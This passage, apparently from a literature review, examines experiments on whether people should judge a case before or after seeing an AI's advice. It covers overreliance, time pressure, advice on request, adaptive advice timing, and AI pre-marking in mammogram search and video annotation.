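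People in the human-first group were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. When the prediction contradicted them, they switched to it 35% of the time. Final accuracy across the experiment was 73%, the same as the AI achieved alone.

On the four students where the AI was wrong, the human-first group's odds of agreeing with it were about 58% higher than the AI-first group's (logistic model coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). If the AI-first group had agreed with wrong advice 40% of the time, for example, the human-first group would have done so about 51% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to this effect. The increase in agreement over all 15 students was much smaller (coefficient 0.18, just short of significance), so most of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong advice.

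This measure of overreliance includes mistakes that people would have made alone. Spillner and colleagues could have used the human-first group's first answers to separate these out, but they don't report that split. Everyone also saw wrong predictions about the same four students, so one or two unusual students could account for much of the effect. Without a group that had no AI, it is hard to know how difficult those four were to predict.

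### Why the results might conflict

Spillner and colleagues say their result conflicts with that of Buçinca and colleagues, and consider whether the imaginary stakes could explain the conflict. They argue that people who didn't care would accept the AI's answer in an AI-first workflow and keep their own first answer in a human-first one. Indifference should therefore have made human-first look better at preventing overreliance, but the result was the opposite.

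They suggest that people who had already spent time on a student were more open to the AI's prediction afterwards, but data from the same project suggest the opposite. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people who did the same task in a human-first workflow, some with other kinds of explanation. The longer people took over their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. If they had taken longer only because they were in doubt, they should have switched more often. This supports the idea that people become committed to an answer they have worked on, and the extra overreliance remains unexplained.

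A better explanation is that the two experiments compared different things. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing designs, only one of which asked for a first answer. They found no significant differences among the three, but each design had only a fraction of the 199 participants, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Later papers, including Agudo and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues, cite the experiment as evidence that judging first reduces overreliance. The pooled result supports a broader claim, that overreliance falls on average when people have to wait for the suggestion, ask for it or answer before seeing it.

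The AI-first groups also seem to have behaved differently in the two tasks. In the meal task, people who saw the suggestion at once followed wrong advice 64% of the time, even though they had about ten ingredients to choose from and would rarely have made the same mistake by chance. Almost anything that made them look at the photograph properly would have helped. In the student task, participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time, but the question had only two answers, so much less of that agreement could have been blind deference. They may already have been thinking for themselves, in which case forcing them to think would have helped less.

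That could explain why judging first didn't help on the student task, but not why it did harm. Perhaps AI-first participants examined the AI's prediction critically, as people who got advice first did in one of Rader and colleagues' studies, while human-first participants treated it as a second opinion on a case they had already finished. Nobody has tested this on the student task.

In the 2025 analysis by Spillner and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right (*a*) and 34% of the time when it was wrong (*b*). Both adoption rates are well above the human-first averages of 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues report, so people gave up their first answers fairly easily on this task.

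### Speed and time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both the speed and the accuracy of decisions made in each order. Their participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules. The best medicine, which was the one that used the most symptoms, scored 1, a valid but inferior medicine scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The simulated AI averaged 0.70 and gave a short reason for each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

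In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timer** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| AI-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
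| Human-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **Timer** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, the two orders did not differ significantly on any measure. With a timer, AI-first participants were faster and overrelied on the AI more than human-first participants, but their scores were about the same. An inferior medicine earned half marks, so copying some of the AI's mistakes lowered scores only a little, and people in a hurry may also have accepted more of its good advice.

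The difference in speed matters when there is a queue. At these rates, 20 minutes is enough for about 29 puzzles in the AI-first workflow and 22 in the human-first one. Multiplying these by the average scores gives roughly 22 points against 17, so the AI-first workflow would get about 30% more done, but it would also pass on more of the AI's errors. Where a copied error has serious consequences, the extra 14 seconds per case in the human-first workflow could easily be justified.

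In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They finished each puzzle about 17 seconds faster when the AI's suggestion came first, whether or not they were timed. People kept working quickly after the timer was removed, so Swaroop and colleagues assigned different people to the timed and untimed conditions in the main experiment. If the same thing happens at work, a busy week could change how staff use an AI in the quieter weeks that follow.

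Some people overrelied much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. When Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two halves by how much they overrelied, the half who overrelied less achieved complementarity and the other half generally did not. In a further group, each puzzle was randomly assigned AI-first help, human-first help or none. Among heavy overreliers under time pressure, judging first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same either way and took longer when judging first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an average over all participants can hide a sizeable benefit for the people most at risk.

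Showing people the AI's suggestion first does not always save time. In a 2021 laboratory experiment on hiring, 122 people in Germany listened to recordings of six job applicants in each of five rounds and chose one to hire. Some saw an automated ranking before listening, some saw it after making an initial choice, and some never saw one. The groups did not differ significantly in speed or in the quality of their choices. However, the ranking was always reliable and almost everyone was choosing a top applicant by the fourth round, so the experiment was a weak test of accuracy and could not test overreliance. People who chose first were more satisfied with their decisions and gained confidence in their ability to select staff faster. Judging first is evidently not always less pleasant, although the results on cognitive forcing might suggest that it is.

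### What the set-ups leave untested

Only Green and Chen used a working model. In the other experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of case, such as blurred images, and an attentive user can learn to recognise them. When researchers assign errors at random, users have less to learn, so the experiment may understate how well people can choose which advice to follow in either order.

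The simulated systems were also right only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Such systems suit experiments on overreliance, because participants see many mistakes, but we can learn little from them about an AI that is much better than its users. In the student task, a real model would have been right more than 95% of the time and people working alone about 67%. With a gap that wide, the yes-or-no formula usually favours whichever order makes people follow advice more readily.

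Participants' mistakes harmed no one, and accuracy had little effect on their pay. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone a flat £3, and Buçinca and colleagues added a $3 bonus only for the top performer in each batch. Participants also did not always read closely. In part of the data that Spillner and colleagues analysed in 2025, the explanation for one student contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. They had little reason to read on, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. A doctor or a judge might check more carefully, or might follow the AI more often to avoid sole blame for a mistake.

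Participants in the student task got no feedback after each case, so they had no direct way to learn when the AI was unreliable. Feedback does not always help, though, because in another of Green and Chen's conditions, AI-first participants learned the real outcome after every case, and their average scores fell from 0.774 to 0.751 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.779 for loans. After seeing whether the first person had defaulted, many began giving extreme estimates near 0% or 100%. None of these experiments combined such feedback with a human-first workflow.

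Most sessions lasted well under an hour. That is too short to show whether people lose skill after months of checking an AI's answers, or whether they start entering careless first answers because they know the AI will answer next.

Finally, the groups that stand for "AI-first" had quite different experiences, and two of the experiments had no unaided group.

| Experiment | What AI-first participants saw | Unaided group |
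|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Profile with the algorithm's estimate | Yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Photograph with a suggestion and explanation, sometimes with the AI's confidence | Yes |
| Agudo and colleagues | Witness statements, then a rating to confirm or change | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | Student data with a prediction, half with an explanation | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Puzzle with a recommendation and explanation | Yes |

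Showing the AI's answer first may be safer when it comes with an explanation that people can check in a few seconds, as in the alien puzzles, than when it is a bare rating. A difference in results between two experiments may therefore come from their AI-first groups as much as from the effect of judging first. In all five experiments, people could also examine the case before or while they read the AI's answer. None made people work through the advice before they saw the case, the arrangement that produced the best estimates in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie studies.

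## Experiments in which the AI's timing depends on the case

A system can vary the order from case to case. It can show the AI's answer only when the person asks for it or only when it differs from the person's own, or it can choose the order by estimating whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This is meant to help people follow more correct advice without also following more incorrect advice.

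### Advice on request

Buçinca and colleagues pooled advice on request with other cognitive forcing designs, so the effect of advice on request alone was unclear. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in the first of three preregistered experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Online participants in Germany saw two photographs of men's faces and decided whether they showed the same man, a task similar to a passport check at a border. The AI was a working face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

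In this experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. For half the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the faces. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Kokje and colleagues report odds ratios, which the table converts into accuracy for a typical person and a typical pair. These percentages are somewhat higher than plain averages.

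| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown with the faces | 96% | 69% |
| On request: person asked | 97% | 62% |
| On request: person did not ask | 94% | 81% |

People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically, mainly on pairs where it was right. They probably asked when they were unsure and so willing to follow it. Not asking kept them from being misled, but it also meant they missed some corrections. The loss in accuracy where the AI was right was less than one percentage point, and the gain where it was wrong was about six points. These roughly cancelled out because the AI was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong.

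Factors other than need also affect how often people ask for advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants requested advice substantially less often when money was at stake.

In the second face-matching experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. A score for how similar the two faces were appeared either automatically or when they pressed a key. When the score was on request, they asked for it on 12% of pairs where the verdict was right and 20% where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. Even so, accuracy was about the same whether the score was automatic or on request, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

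People who asked for the score agreed with the AI less often than people who saw it automatically. This made them less accurate when the AI was right (about 94% against 95% for a typical person and pair). When the AI was wrong, their average accuracy was the highest of any group, but not significantly so. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request a verdict when they are undecided and a similarity score when they already distrust the verdict, and a score alone gives them little reason to change their minds.

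### Advice only after a disagreement

The third experiment is the closest laboratory test of prompted reconsideration. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown alongside them, and 40 in a human-first workflow where the verdict appeared only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change that answer. Participants knew that a prompt meant the AI disagreed with them, not necessarily that they were wrong.

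Both AI workflows produced better results than working without AI, and the difference between the two workflows was not significant. The percentages below are calculated from the shares of right and wrong decisions that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | First answer, before any prompt | Final answer, with prompts | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pairs | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 89.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
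| Right, when the AI was wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |

Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also give the rate of agreement with the AI. When the AI was right, people ended up agreeing with it 96% of the time with prompts and 94% in the AI-first workflow. When it was wrong, they ended up agreeing 38% of the time with prompts and 28% in the AI-first workflow. Both differences were significant.

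Prompts appeared on about 15% of pairs, and the AI was right in 64% of these disagreements. People switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right (*a*) and 16% when it was wrong (*b*). The gap is about three times as wide as in the averages from Berger and colleagues, so these participants were unusually good at choosing which advice to follow. Some of that skill may have come from looking at the faces again, which the experiment can't rule out because no group looked twice without AI. Participants were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

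Kokje and colleagues conclude that prompts reduced overreliance. In the prompted workflow, people accepted wrong advice on 0.9% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% in the AI-first workflow. But the AI-first figure includes mistakes that people would have made alone. In the prompted workflow, people's first answers matched the AI's mistake on another 1.9% of pairs, and no prompt appeared. Including these pairs raises the prompted workflow's figure to 2.8%, which is worse than the AI-first figure.

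Kokje and colleagues also find that the prompted workflow does better on the AI's mistakes when they leave out the pairs with no prompt. This comparison is unfair because it removes people's own errors from one workflow but not the other. The experiment provides better evidence that prompts help people use correct advice. People gave a wrong final answer despite a correct AI verdict on 4.0% of pairs with prompts and 5.6% of pairs in the AI-first workflow.

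The results for wrong verdicts come from only nine face pairs, and each person saw three of them in each workflow, so the results could easily change with other faces. Whatever faces are used, a system that prompts only when the person and the AI disagree cannot catch an error they share. Safety-net prompts in screening programmes have the same limitation.

### Setting the order by who is likelier to be right

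Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to choose the better order for each case. Their participants used five facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. Software turned these answers into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For every new case, the system found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and applied the participant's rules to them. If the rules got most of those right, the participant would probably get the new case right too.

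The estimate gives less weight to cases that are less similar:

estimated chance of being right = average over the ten cases of [*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5]

Here *r* is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't. The weight *w* is 2 / (2 + *d*), where *d* measures how far the past case is from the new one. An identical case gets full weight, while a very different one contributes a value close to 0.5, whether or not the rules got it right. If all ten cases are at a distance of 1 and the rules get eight right, the estimate is 70%.

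The system then compares this estimate with the AI's confidence. The participant judges first if the AI is 60% confident, but sees the AI's answer first if it is 80% confident.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 81% of their later decisions. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76% of the time. A simpler method, which favours the AI whenever the AI's confidence is above 70%, was right 67% of the time.

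The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. After the first 20 cases, they judged 20 more, and the AI was right on 70% of these.

| Condition | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | No AI | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | Human-first or AI-first, depending on the estimates | 76.7% |
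| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation every time, but the AI's answer only when the AI seemed likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three designs that used the estimate achieved complementarity. Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027), by about one case in 20. The benefit came mainly from people following wrong advice less often. When the AI was right, agreement with it did not differ significantly between the AI-confidence group and the three others.

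This improvement is hard to attribute to the changing order, because Ma and colleagues had no group that judged first in every case. Such a group might have resisted wrong advice just as well. Direct display also did almost as well without changing the order, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the estimate itself. In the adaptive workflow, 53% of participants said they thought harder when they had to answer first, while 46% said the order had little influence on them.

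Adaptive recommendation had a clearer drawback. When the system judged the person more likely to be right, it withheld the AI's answer, even when that answer would have corrected a mistake. People in this group also seemed to get used to working without the AI, and they did worse than the AI-confidence group on cases where the AI was right but had low confidence.

### Deciding whether to show advice at all

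Withholding wrong advice should do more to stop it from misleading people than changing when it appears, but it is hard to know in advance which advice is wrong. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used the person's first answer as a clue. With Green and Chen's defendant task, they trained a model on 6,250 earlier human predictions to estimate when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

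In the experiment, 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. Scores are again 1 minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When advice appeared after the first estimate | Score | Adopted the advice exactly, when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random, on about a third of cases | 0.755 | 68% |
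| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned policy showed advice on 37% of cases and beat the ordinary human-first workflow by a small but significant margin. The last row gives an upper limit on what could be gained by choosing the right moments to show advice. No real system could reach it, because it uses the actual outcomes.

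If estimates above 30% count as high risk, the policy reduced the share of harmless defendants wrongly classed as high risk from 38% to 23%, compared with always showing advice, but raised the share of violators missed from 42% to 51%. A court that cared most about missed violators might therefore prefer always showing advice, despite its lower score.

People also followed advice much more readily when they saw it less often. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice were more likely to adopt it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Seeing less advice may also have helped people keep more of their own judgement. Without advice, they gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their first estimates, and these were more accurate than their other estimates. The algorithm never gave zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped giving zero themselves. Under the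 learned policy, people still gave zero 11% of the time.

A system can also use the case alone to decide whether to show advice, before the person answers. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of advice on a case as people's expected error rate without it minus their expected error rate with it. Their system shows advice only where this value is positive, and if it can show only a limited amount, it starts with the cases where the value is highest. An AI's confidence is not enough to make this choice, because it measures how hard a case is for the AI, not whether people will do better with its answer.

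In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice selectively, with a target of 30% of emails, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 545 people in total, to compare letting their system choose when to show advice with letting people request it. On noisy photographs, accuracy was 80% when the system chose and 77% when people did (p = 0.025). On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which was not a significant difference.

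The email result may partly reflect how people treated advice they had not requested. They agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 96% for advice they had requested. The pattern was similar in the face-matching experiment. People who request advice are probably less sure of their answer, so some of this gap would exist even if nobody minded unrequested advice. If the system had imposed the AI's answer whenever it showed advice, email accuracy would have been 85%, which suggests that the system timed its advice fairly well and that people rejected some good advice.

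### How users respond when advice is sometimes missing

*When not to help* (2025) simulated how withholding advice can change the way people treat the advice they do get. Simulated users were right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. But the simulation assumed that redundant advice makes people less engaged, so it can't show whether real users behave that way.

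An experiment with real users suggests that some do. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions in a human-first workflow. One group always received advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, but they withheld its advice on two early decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

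Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, occasional withholding raised acceptance of this later advice from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which was not a significant change. The more confident users also reported less mental effort, so they may have been tired of weighing advice.

Another possible explanation is that constant advice put people off because some of it was pointless. When one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended an alternative that was no better than a good choice the person might already have made. The experiment also measured whether people switched to the recommended option, but on the last two decisions that option was sometimes only as good as their own, so higher acceptance doesn't always mean better decisions.

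### What the system and its users need to know

All these systems need information about people's abilities, and the ways of getting it have different drawbacks. Ma and colleagues' method requires 20 unaided decisions and a round of rule editing from each user, and it doesn't update as the user improves. Giacchetta and colleagues' method requires data on the same cases judged both with and without advice. Noti and Chen's method is probably the easiest to adopt, because a human-first workflow already collects people's first answers, but their model needed thousands of past predictions with known outcomes.

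Other systems learn what helps each person as that person works. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built one that tries different kinds of help and keeps those that lead to fewer mistakes. For each case, it can show nothing, a model's answer or the views of several human annotators. It clearly helped on an image task in which the researchers had given each source different strengths. On general-knowledge questions, where most people did better with the language model's answers, it was no better than always showing those answers. The experiments had only 80 participants. The system also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer.

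A system may also need to predict whether the person will accept its advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an early algorithm that offers advice only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. This avoids advice that would probably change nothing, but it could leave overconfident people with the least help on the cases where they most need it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also models acceptance, but weighs it against the expected loss from a wrong decision.

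Leaving the choice to users avoids the need for such models, but it only works if users know when they need help. In a small study by Ma and colleagues, people's confidence in their answers was unrelated to their accuracy. The face-matching participants did ask for similarity scores more often when the AI was wrong, but this didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Using an estimate of who is likelier to be right only to set the order might improve accuracy only slightly, even if the estimate is perfect. Take the earlier example of a person who is right 75% of the time, and suppose that the AI is right 85% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half. With the adoption rates assumed there, accuracy would be 77.6% with human-first, 77.8% with AI-first, and 79.0% with AI-first used only where the AI is more accurate than the person. If the system assigned the wrong order to a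 quarter of the cases, the gain over always using AI-first would fall from 1.2 points to about half a point.

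## Experiments in which the AI marks objects before people look

In the experiments described so far, the AI suggested an answer to a question that people were answering anyway. Pre-marking also affects where people look, so the AI's two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A false mark gives the person something extra to check and may lead them to report an object that isn't there. When the AI misses an object, there is no mark to reject, so the person can find it only by searching what the AI left unmarked.

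Suppose a team has 10,000 images, 50 of which contain a target. Its AI marks 45 of the images with a target (90%) and about 497 of those without one (5%). Someone who checks only these roughly 540 images has about 95% fewer to look at, but never sees the other five targets.

In an experiment by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), people searched mammograms (breast X-rays) for rare cancers. Participants who saw marks on some images missed 5.6% of the marked cancers and 25.8% of the cancers on images without a mark. Those who never saw any marks missed 10.2%. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 images to give a rough estimate of how many cancers people would find using other workflows.

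| Workflow | Images to look at | Targets found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the marked images | about 540 | 42.5 |
| Search every image, no marks | 10,000 | 44.9 |
| Search every image with the marks showing | 10,000 | 46.2 |
| Search every image, then check marks on those judged clean | 10,000, and about 500 again | 47.6 |

The human-first row, the last one, is optimistic because it assumes that people search as carefully as they would if no marks were coming, and that the targets the AI misses are no harder for people than the others. It also assumes that people accept 59% of the correct marks on targets they overlooked, which is how often Kokje and colleagues' participants switched to a correct verdict.

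That acceptance rate may be too high for rare targets. When the marks come first, about one in 12 is correct. When people search first, they find most of the marked targets themselves, so fewer than five of the remaining 500 marks show a target they missed. People who learn that 99 in 100 of these marks are false could easily start dismissing them all. If they accepted fewer than about 28% of the correct ones, they would find fewer targets than people who saw the marks from the start.

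### What happens to unmarked targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an AI. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

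In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls, with red circles in place of an AI's marks. People looked at less of the display when it had marks, and they were more likely to miss a T if the circle was around something else.

The 2017 mammogram experiment tested missing marks as well as misplaced ones. Each of 24 people without medical training searched 5,000 mammograms. The researchers had pasted a cancer into 2% of the images. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a red box around it, 20% had a box around some other spot, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box. Kunar and colleagues chose these rates to resemble those of the software of the time, which found between 57% and 85% of cancers. The same people also searched a shorter set in which half the images had a cancer.

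| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 2% of images | Cancer in 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Box elsewhere | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| Separate group, never any boxes | 10.2% | 0.7% |

When cancers were rare, people who saw the AI's boxes were about two and a half times as likely to miss an unmarked cancer as people who worked without boxes. Across all cancers, people with boxes missed about 11.5%, so the help with marked cancers did not make up for the extra misses among unmarked ones. This harm almost disappeared when half the images had a cancer. A test in which targets are much more common than at work can therefore make an AI's failures to mark them look harmless.

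In these two experiments, people looked for one particular cancer. Two later experiments in the same paper, in which people looked for any of eight masses, four of them cancerous, had different results. When targets were rare, people missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers, slightly fewer than the 20.0% missed by a separate group without boxes. But they reported a mass on 32% of the clean images with no box and 47% of those with a false box, compared with 13% in the group without boxes. The boxes seem to have made people readier to report a mass anywhere, so the main harm was false alarms. Someone who answers "yes" more often will also get more unmarked cancers right by luck.

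Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether the harm depends on how good the marks are. They had 163 people, most of them online, search for a T among Ls behind a grainy pattern that resembled breast tissue. A third of the displays had a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every display with a T. The circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. They also saw a circle on half the displays without a T.

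| | No marks | Unreliable marks (25%) | Reliable marks (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, all targets | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Found, mark on the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found, mark elsewhere | – | 62% | 42% |
| Seconds spent on marked displays with no target | – | 4.5 | 3.3 |

People with reliable marks found the most targets overall, but they did much worse than the others when the mark was in the wrong place. They also gave up sooner when there was no target. People who never saw marks spent 4.4 seconds on the same displays, over a second longer. Those with reliable marks hurried even when a display had no mark, though slightly less.

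People had some reason to give up early after finding that a reliable mark was false. At these rates, the chance that the target was somewhere else was then 20%, compared with 43% when an unreliable mark was false and 33% when there were no marks. Still, a 20% chance of a cancer would justify a longer look. Online participants may also give up more readily. *Errors in visual search* (2025) compared similar experiments and found that people online missed more targets and stopped sooner than people in an eye-tracking laboratory.

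If this result holds for real systems, a more accurate AI leaves fewer targets unmarked but makes people more likely to miss each unmarked one. The marks can still help overall, as they did here. Testing the AI alone would show how many targets it leaves unmarked, but not how many of those targets people would still find.

### Marks during the search or after it

Kunar compared the two orders directly in 2022. In one experiment, 20 students searched 1,000 mammograms with the boxes already showing, and 1,000 in a human-first workflow. A tenth of the images had a cancer. As in the 2017 experiment, a box surrounded 60% of the cancers, and the other 40% had a misplaced box or no box.

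The students missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Searching first helped only on images where the box was in the wrong place. On images with a cancer and no box, the two orders did not differ significantly. When the box was on the cancer, searching first raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" found it easier to dismiss the box.

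An AI that marks more of the cancers could reverse this result, because people would see more correct boxes, which they sometimes dismiss, and fewer misplaced ones, which can mislead them. If the effects stayed the same size, people would miss fewer cancers in the AI-first workflow once the AI correctly marked more than roughly 75% to 85% of them, depending on how the reported averages weight the three kinds of image. The 11% figure also suggests that the human-first row in the earlier example overstates how many targets people would find. If they missed 11% of the marked targets there, they would find about 44.5 of the 50, fewer than with the marks showing from the start.

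The students answered only "present" or "absent", without pointing to the cancer. A student who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for cancer would therefore have been marked correct if the image had a real cancer elsewhere. This could explain some of the advantage of searching first, all of which came from images with a misplaced box and a real cancer elsewhere. But if students had simply trusted the boxes more after searching, they should also have reported cancer more often on cancer-free images with a box, and they did not.

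Using eye tracking, Du-Crow and colleagues found some evidence that people search less carefully when they know that marks will follow: their first search covered less of the image than a search with no marks to come. Kunar replies that people still found more cancers when they searched before seeing the marks. This shows which order worked better in her set-up, but both of her conditions included marks, so the experiment can't show whether the first search was worse than an unaided one. The first search lasted only about 1.3 seconds on average, so it involved little careful searching that the expectation of marks could reduce.

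In another of Kunar's experiments, students searched each image first and then chose whether to see the AI's boxes. They chose to see them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. As when people could request advice in the face-matching task, the students avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also lost some of its corrections.

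Warnings may reduce the harm even when the AI still marks the image first. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people beforehand that the marks could be wrong. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced overreliance, including when cancers were rarer. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tried replacing the box with a message beside the image. They point out that a box attracts attention and covers some of the tissue. A message avoids both problems but can't show the person where to look.

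### How costly it is to correct a mark

Annotators label images, video or text, often to train AI systems. Companies have an AI mark the material first to save time, and how much time this saves depends on which corrections the annotators have to make.

In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied professionals who draw boxes around faces in video so that software can blur them. A face missed in a single frame can reveal who someone is, so missing a face is a more serious error than drawing a false box. Missed faces also take more work to fix, because an annotator can delete a false box from every frame with two clicks but has to draw a missing box by hand and adjust it as the face moves.

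Xu and colleagues therefore built a "zealous" AI that marked almost anything that might be a face, and compared it with a restrained one that marked only high-confidence detections. Both used the same face detector. The restrained version required a confidence of 0.8, while the zealous version accepted confidence as low as 0.01 and then removed duplicates and boxes that lasted less than ten frames. The 78 annotators, in three groups, each labelled 24 clips of 30 seconds and had to check every frame.

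| | Hours per clip | AI alone (F1) | Final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.05 | – | 94.5% |
| Restrained AI | 0.91 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Zealous AI | 0.73 | 90.9% | 96.8% |

The zealous AI alone had a worse F1, a score that falls with both missed faces and false boxes, but annotators who used it finished fastest and missed the fewest faces. On clips with about one face at a time, neither AI saved a significant amount of time. All three groups then labelled 12 more clips without AI. Those who had used the restrained AI were slower than the others on the hardest clips, mainly because of the less experienced annotators. Working with pre-marks can apparently affect how people later work without them.

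The same reasoning applies to someone who checks only marked images. Suppose the team with 10,000 images lowers its AI's threshold, so that the AI marks 98% of the targets and 20% of the clean images. The AI then marks about 2,040 images and leaves one target unmarked. The team checks about 1,500 more images to reach four more targets, or about 375 images per target. If it kept the original threshold and searched all the unmarked images instead, it would check about 1,900 images per additional target. With many thousands of satellite images to screen, lowering the threshold may be the only practical way to reach more targets. But the extra false marks do little harm only if people can dismiss them quickly and still take the next mark seriously.

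The effort of making a correction can also change what people report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online annotators checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. As with pre-marking, they had to confirm or reject a suggestion, though the task did not involve marks on images. When they judged a figure wrong, half the annotators only had to say so, while the others also had to enter the right one.

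People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid accepting errors should therefore make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it, and perhaps have someone else enter the correction. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

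The type of error mattered much more. Annotators caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. Errors are easy to catch when they are plain from the table, and much harder when the checker needs to understand the rules as well as someone doing the work from scratch would.

People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its errors. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so distrust was bound to help. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same people might do worse by rejecting correct suggestions.

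### When agreement between annotators is a gain

Organisations often judge labels by how far annotators agree with one another. Pre-marking usually raises agreement, but the labels may be better or worse.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to separate the two possibilities in a pilot with 18 volunteers. Each volunteer divided ten surveillance videos into events and labelled each event, for example as normal or abnormal. For five of the ten, an AI had already suggested events and labels. Six people labelled each video.

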